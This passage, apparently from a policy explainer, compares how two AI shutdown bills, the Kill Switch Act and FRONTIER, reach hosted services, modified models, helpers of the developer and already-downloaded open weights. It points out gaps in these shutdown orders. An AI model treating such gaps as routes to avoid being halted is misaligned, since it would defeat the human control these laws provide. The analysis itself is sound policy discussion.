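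Both bills also work only if a company is able to carry out the order. The Kill Switch Act applies to large hosted services, so it would not cover a mid-sized firm running a licensed copy of someone else's model. FRONTIER is broader because its orders also cover modified versions of the model and bind anyone who knowingly helps the developer continue the banned activity. An independent firm that runs its own copy might still argue that it is not acting together with the developer. An order under either bill could not recall open weights that people have already downloaded.
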